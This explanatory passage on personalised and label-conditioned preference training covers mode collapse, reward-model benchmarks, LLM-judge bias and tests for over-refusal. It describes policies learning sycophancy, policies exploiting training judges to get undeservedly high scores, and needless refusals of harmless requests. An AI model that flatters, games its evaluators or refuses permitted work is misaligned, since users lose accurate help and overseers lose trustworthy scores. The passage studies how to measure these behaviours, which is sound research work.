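Even a reward that fits one person perfectly can lead to a different kind of collapse, where the policy gives nearly the same answer every time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 language models, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

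Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the scores for answers to unrelated prompts, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. A better comparison is with answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8 simply because they share a prompt. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than their original comparison suggested.

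Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. People have long compared time to a river too, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be. The studies also didn't isolate the effect of preference training, so they show repetition but don't establish its cause.

There is a mathematical reason to expect preference training to contribute. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the best policy for two answers when a share p of choices favours the first. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by log(p / (1 − p)), and the policy's objective divides that difference by β. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the result is

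π(first) / π(second) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Slocum and colleagues say that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy would give the first answer.

| Share of choices for the first answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.99% |

A correct label does not prevent this, because the same calculation applies to one person's choices. Someone who would pick the river six times in ten would get it 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Real training usually stops short of the best policy, so the effect should be weaker in practice but in the same direction.

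The objective averages the rewards of single answers, so 50 copies of the top-scoring metaphor get a higher average reward than 50 different good ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the collapse into repeated answers to the objective itself, not only to faulty rewards or poor tuning. Ordinary scores can also miss this collapse because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, each repeated answer is still good when a judge reads it alone.

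Errors in the reward model add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, and found that reward models matched human ratings less closely when answers were about equally good or people disagreed. If two metaphors deserve the same score but the reward model mistakenly gives one 0.05 more, the best policy at β = 0.01 multiplies the starting model's odds of choosing that one over the other by about 148.

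Slocum and colleagues' remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy close to its starting model. With the variety weight set to 1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, an 80/20 split in preferences produces an 80/20 split in answers. Their method gave more varied answers than standard DPO and reduced quality less than raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random. The best setting was between the usual one and the one that matches preferences exactly, perhaps because some disagreement in the data is noise. *Forty Shades of Blue* instead conditions the policy on a "mode", so that different values can lead to different good answers.

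Variety is most useful when someone will see or test several answers. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another, and a new problem can only be solved with the second. At β = 0.1, the chance that at least one of ten attempts uses the second technique is 16%, compared with 99% if the policy kept the original proportions. But variety doesn't replace personalisation, because a person who dislikes river metaphors and asks for one metaphor gains little from a policy that uses them half the time.

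### The case for stopping at group labels

Personal rewards require a record of each person's choices, or weights that summarise them, and those weights may reveal things the person never stated. Dong and colleagues call for strong privacy safeguards. Barreto and colleagues' design could reduce the risk, because the shared features can be trained centrally while each person's weights are learned locally. A label such as "beginner" reveals much less, and the user can change it.

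Sparse data is a more immediate obstacle. Few casual users would rank ten pairs of full answers, let alone 30, and Barreto and colleagues' results suggest that using only five comparisons could be worse than using none. A group label works from the first message, so a developer could start with one and add personal weights only after collecting enough comparisons to improve on the label.

The third risk is that the policy learns to tell people what they want to hear. A reward fitted to someone's choices treats a preference for agreement like a preference for short answers. If a person often chooses answers that confirm a mistaken belief, a high weight on agreement fits the data well, and online training would teach the policy to agree. Dong and colleagues warn of filter bubbles, stronger biases and political polarisation. Group labels reduce this risk but don't remove it, since a whole group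 can share a mistake. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could fix the weights on those features for everyone and let only the others vary.

Group labels alone still serve some people badly, like the Personal-LLM user whom the majority matched only a third of the time. Before collecting personal data, a developer could ask several people with the same label to judge the same pairs. If they agree as often as the TL;DR annotators did, personal rewards will add little. If they split as evenly as the P-SOUPS personas did, a finer label might explain the split without a record of each person's choices, as "expert" and "beginner" do for the Git question.

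## Testing a conditioned system

A model trained with labels can improve for reasons unrelated to them, such as better data or longer training. To find out what the labels contributed, a developer has to check that they change the model's rankings and answers in the right direction. The developer also needs to know how well the same training would have worked without them.

### Reward models and stated preferences

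In the benchmark from *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), as in the RPR datasets, every answer is the right one for some user. The benchmark has 1,097 test cases in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each case has four answers to one request, in styles that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then rewrote the request four times, so that each version suits a different answer. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers.

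A reward model that ignored the preference would rank the four answers in the same order for every version. The top-ranked answer would win all three comparisons in the version where it was right, and the others would win two, one and none in theirs. The model would therefore get 6 of the 12 comparisons right, or 50%, and pick the right answer of the four 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

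Among 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a conventional reward model that outputs one number, had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four answers at once, was best at picking the right answer out of four. It did so 49.27% of the time, compared with 49.16% for Skywork.

Two paraphrases of each version bring the total to twelve prompts per case. A reward model passes the consistency test if all three wordings of a version lead to the same complete ranking. Skywork passed 57.95% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16.34%, so the larger model's choices depended heavily on wording. A model that ignored the prompt would pass every time, so consistency means little without accuracy. Two models trained with DPO were about as consistent as Skywork, at 56% and 59%, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%.

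RMGAP states the preference in the user's prompt, not in a separate label. It therefore tests whether a reward model can adapt to a purpose, but not whether it would follow a system prompt like InternLM2's. A developer could test that by moving the preference into the label and leaving the original request unchanged. The prompts in the "safety" domain are all harmless, and Zhou and Li removed standard refusals, so Skywork's 73.24% there measures how well it judges style, not harm.

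*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) put the preference in a separate context by giving six models a profile of an invented user along with two answers to a question. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without the profile to about 75% with it. The full profile had about 200 statements about the user's values and four about style. When the models received only the relevant statements, the best accuracy was over 99%, partly because the benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4.1 got right under that condition. The gap still suggests that a short, relevant label is much easier to apply than a long description of a person.

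The models also gave style too much influence. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the preferred style, with no instruction about which to prioritise, the models chose the answer with the matching style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. A test of labels should include such conflicts, since a model can appear to respond to the labels by adjusting only its tone.

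### From reward accuracy to the trained policy

A conditional reward model must also judge ordinary quality well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one acceptable answer out of four. The sixth, "ties", checks that it doesn't strongly favour one correct answer over another, such as "red" over "green" as a colour of the rainbow. *RM-OPD* (2026) includes the benchmark among eight test suites for reward models and judges.

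The leading model in the original results averaged 84.1%, but its scores ranged from 98.4% for staying on topic to 66.3% for following precise instructions. Ranking models by their worst domain instead of their average changes the order. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge, averaged 82.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%, but on precise instructions, the weakest domain for both, Gemini scored 61.9% and LMUnit 54.4%.

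These scores predict how well a reward model will pick from finished answers more reliably than how well it will train a policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 ready-made answers, and the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different starting model than the policy or had learned from different prompts.

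Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model that stood in for human judgement. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Results were similar with accuracy figures from RewardBench 2.

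One reason is that some errors are harmless in training. Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt average a reward of 0.6, and the reward model gives a good answer 0.3 and a bad one 0.4. The ranking is wrong, but both answers fall below the average, so training generally makes neither more likely. If the bad answer scored 0.9 instead, training would reinforce it. Ordinary accuracy counts one error in either case. When Shang and colleagues excluded harmless errors, the predictions usually improved but remained poor.

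A conditional reward model's average reward can differ between labels, so the same mistake may be harmless under "expert" and damaging under "beginner". Developers should measure the model's accuracy separately for each label, using answers from the policy they intend to train.

Other measures may better predict the quality of trained policies. For reward models that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy on one dataset and policy quality, compared with 0.95 for a score that also took the reasoning into account. For individual preferences, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report a rank correlation of 0.37 between their benchmark and the results of PPO. This figure comes from six reward models and could easily be due to chance, although they call the benchmark a faithful predictor.

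### Helpfulness and the judge

Reward accuracy is a poor guide, so the policy needs its own tests. Helpfulness is usually measured by a win rate, with a language model as the judge. The judge must be given the label. Otherwise it would apply its own standard for a good answer, and might mark down a one-line Git command that was exactly what an expert wanted. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalised dialogue, found that the apparent value of personalisation depended strongly on whether the evaluator knew the user.

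Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the same remedy as Gupta and colleagues, counting a win only if the verdict stays the same when the order is reversed. Suppose a labelled policy wins 45 of 100 comparisons in both orders and loses 30 in both. In the other 25, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. The fair result is 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties. If the developer had always shown the labelled policy's answer first, the policy would have appeared to win 70.

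Reversing the order of the answers doesn't remove a judge's preference for certain models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour their own answers and those of related models. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes research suggesting that judges prefer text they find more predictable, which may partly explain this bias. The bias matters for conditional training when the same model writes the preference labels and judges the result, as GPT-4o did for CoSAlign.

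A judge may also prefer a related model because that model is better, and comparisons alone cannot separate the model's quality from the judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the general point that any correction relies on an assumption from outside the data. A length-controlled win rate, for example, corrects only for length, under its own assumptions. Tasks with checkable answers can help, because they show whether a judge still prefers a related model's answer when that answer is wrong.

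The judge used in training is the least suitable one for the final test. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with small judge models that had learned from a larger one. When these judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the maximum score from the training judge, while the larger judge's scores rose and then fell. A judge that wasn't used in training can also be unreliable. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, some policies learned to give answers that also got undeservedly high scores from the larger judge and GPT-4.1. People therefore need to read a sample of the answers even when the scores are high.

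### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Harmlessness needs two tests, one for harmful answers and one for refusals of harmless requests. A policy can pass the first by refusing everything or the second by answering everything, without judging which requests are harmful.

Besides its 250 safe prompts, XSTest has 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The table shows how two useless policies would score.

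| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Correct decisions over all 450 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 56% |

The last column favours the policy that answers everything only because the test has more safe prompts than unsafe ones. Reporting the two error rates separately avoids this problem. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does this with two held-out sets of 1,539 prompts each, one of requests that a model should refuse and one of similar requests that it should answer.

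XSTest may be getting too easy for the strongest models, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). That paper also uses OR-Bench-Toxic, a set of 600 harmful prompts, to catch models that avoid harm by refusing too much or avoid refusals by answering too much. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers a newer test, XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and a version for longer conversations.

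A refusal classifier can't measure harm by itself. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used a classifier that sorted replies into refusing, hedging and engaging. Some Anthropic models responded to dangerous requests by directing the user to sources of support. The classifier counted these replies as engaging, although they did not help with the request. Treating every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful would have made these models look unsafe. A second check should therefore test whether the reply provides the harmful content the user requested.

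When the label is a safety rule, as in CoSA, whether the policy should comply with a request depends on the label. Developers can give the policy the same request under a rule that permits it and a rule that forbids it, and record two kinds of error: refusing the permitted request and complying with the forbidden one. A policy that ignores the rule will respond the same way in both cases, so it will make one of these errors.

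### Swapping and removing the label

The most direct way to test whether a policy uses its label is to change the label and keep everything else fixed. But the size of the resulting drop in performance is easy to misread. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, where the condition was a user's history instead of a label. Their system sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. They froze a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained a small add-on to use the history.

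| History in training | History in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | User's own | 79.4% |
| User's own | Other users' articles, matched by category and similarity | 78.4% |
| User's own | A similar user's | 75.8% |
| User's own | None | 74.5% |
| User's own | A random user's | 69.2% |
| None | None | 77.1% |

Removing the history only at test time lowered performance by 4.8 points. A model trained without the history did only 2.3 points worse than the full system, because it had learned to do the task without it. The removal test therefore made the history look about twice as useful as it was.

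Using a random user's history exaggerated the benefit even more, with a drop of 10.1 points. A wrong history can mislead the model, and a random user also tends to read about different topics. The drop was only 0.9 points when the replacement articles came from other users but were in the same categories and had similar content, so most of the apparent personalisation came from the topics in the history.

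The advantage over a similar user's history was 3.2 points for users in the training data, but for users absent from training it was 0.65 points and could have been zero. Conditional models need the same check with new prompts and, if the label is free text, new wordings of the label.

A label can also work as an arbitrary code. Romanova and colleagues trained the system with each user's history replaced by a similar user's, using the same replacement every time. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with the correct histories. The model may have learned what each borrowed history stood for, or it may have learned from the history's topics. InternLM2's system prompts may have worked partly this way. To test this, a developer could replace each prompt with a meaningless code and train again. If the gain remained, it would not come from the prompts' wording.

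In a fair swap test, the wrong label should be plausible, as when "expert" and "beginner" are swapped on the Git question. Putting a poetry label on a proof might disrupt the model's output without showing that the model has learned what either label means.

### A test plan and an invented result

A developer could combine these checks as follows:

1. Train one system with labels and another without them, using the same data, starting model and number of steps. Repeat both with several random seeds. If the label goes to both the reward model and the policy, also train versions in which only one of them receives it.
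2. Test the labelled policy with the correct label, with a plausible wrong one and with none. Always judge the answers by the correct label.
3. Report every domain separately, along with the average, the lowest score and the largest fall compared with unlabelled training.
4. Use a judge that played no part in training, show it each pair in both orders, and have people read some of the answers.

InternLM2's developers made the first comparison for the reward model but not for the policy. Repeated runs matter because chance differences can be as large as the effect of a label. Romanova and colleagues trained one simpler version of their system twice with the same seed, and accuracy still differed by a point between the runs.

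The invented results below show the percentage of prompts that each policy handles well, with 200 test prompts in each domain.

| Domain | Trained without labels | Trained with labels, correct label | Wrong label | No label at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60 | 68 | 59 | 63 |
| Summaries | 54 | 66 | 50 | 53 |
| Code | 62 | 63 | 63 | 62 |
| Safety | 80 | 71 | 60 | 70 |
| Average | 64 | 67 | 58 | 62 |
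| Lowest score | 54 | 63 | 50 | 53 |

Labelled training raises the average score by three points and the lowest score by nine, but safety falls from 80 to 71. Neither summary figure shows this drop because safety began as the strongest domain. The plan therefore includes the largest fall in any domain as well as the lowest score.

The swap test would also miss the problem. On safety prompts, the policy scores 11 points higher with the correct label than with the wrong one, so it uses the label, but training without labels would have produced a higher score. Suppose half of the safety prompts are harmful and half are harmless. If correct refusals rose from 90% to 92% while correct answers to harmless requests fell from 70% to 50%, the whole loss would come from over-refusal. The developer could then check whether the reward used with the safety label favours refusals too strongly, or add more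 harmless prompts under that label.

In code, the label makes almost no difference. The purpose may already be clear from the prompt, or the label may not affect the reward model's scores there. Scoring the same pair of answers with the reward model under each label would help to decide between these explanations.

Small differences between scores may also be sampling error. With 200 prompts, the difference between two independent scores near 75% has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The fall in safety is roughly twice that size, but the one-point gain in code is too small to be evidence of improvement. Testing many domains also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 domains were unchanged and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing to fall, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%, so it is worth retesting an apparent fall on new prompts before changing the training.
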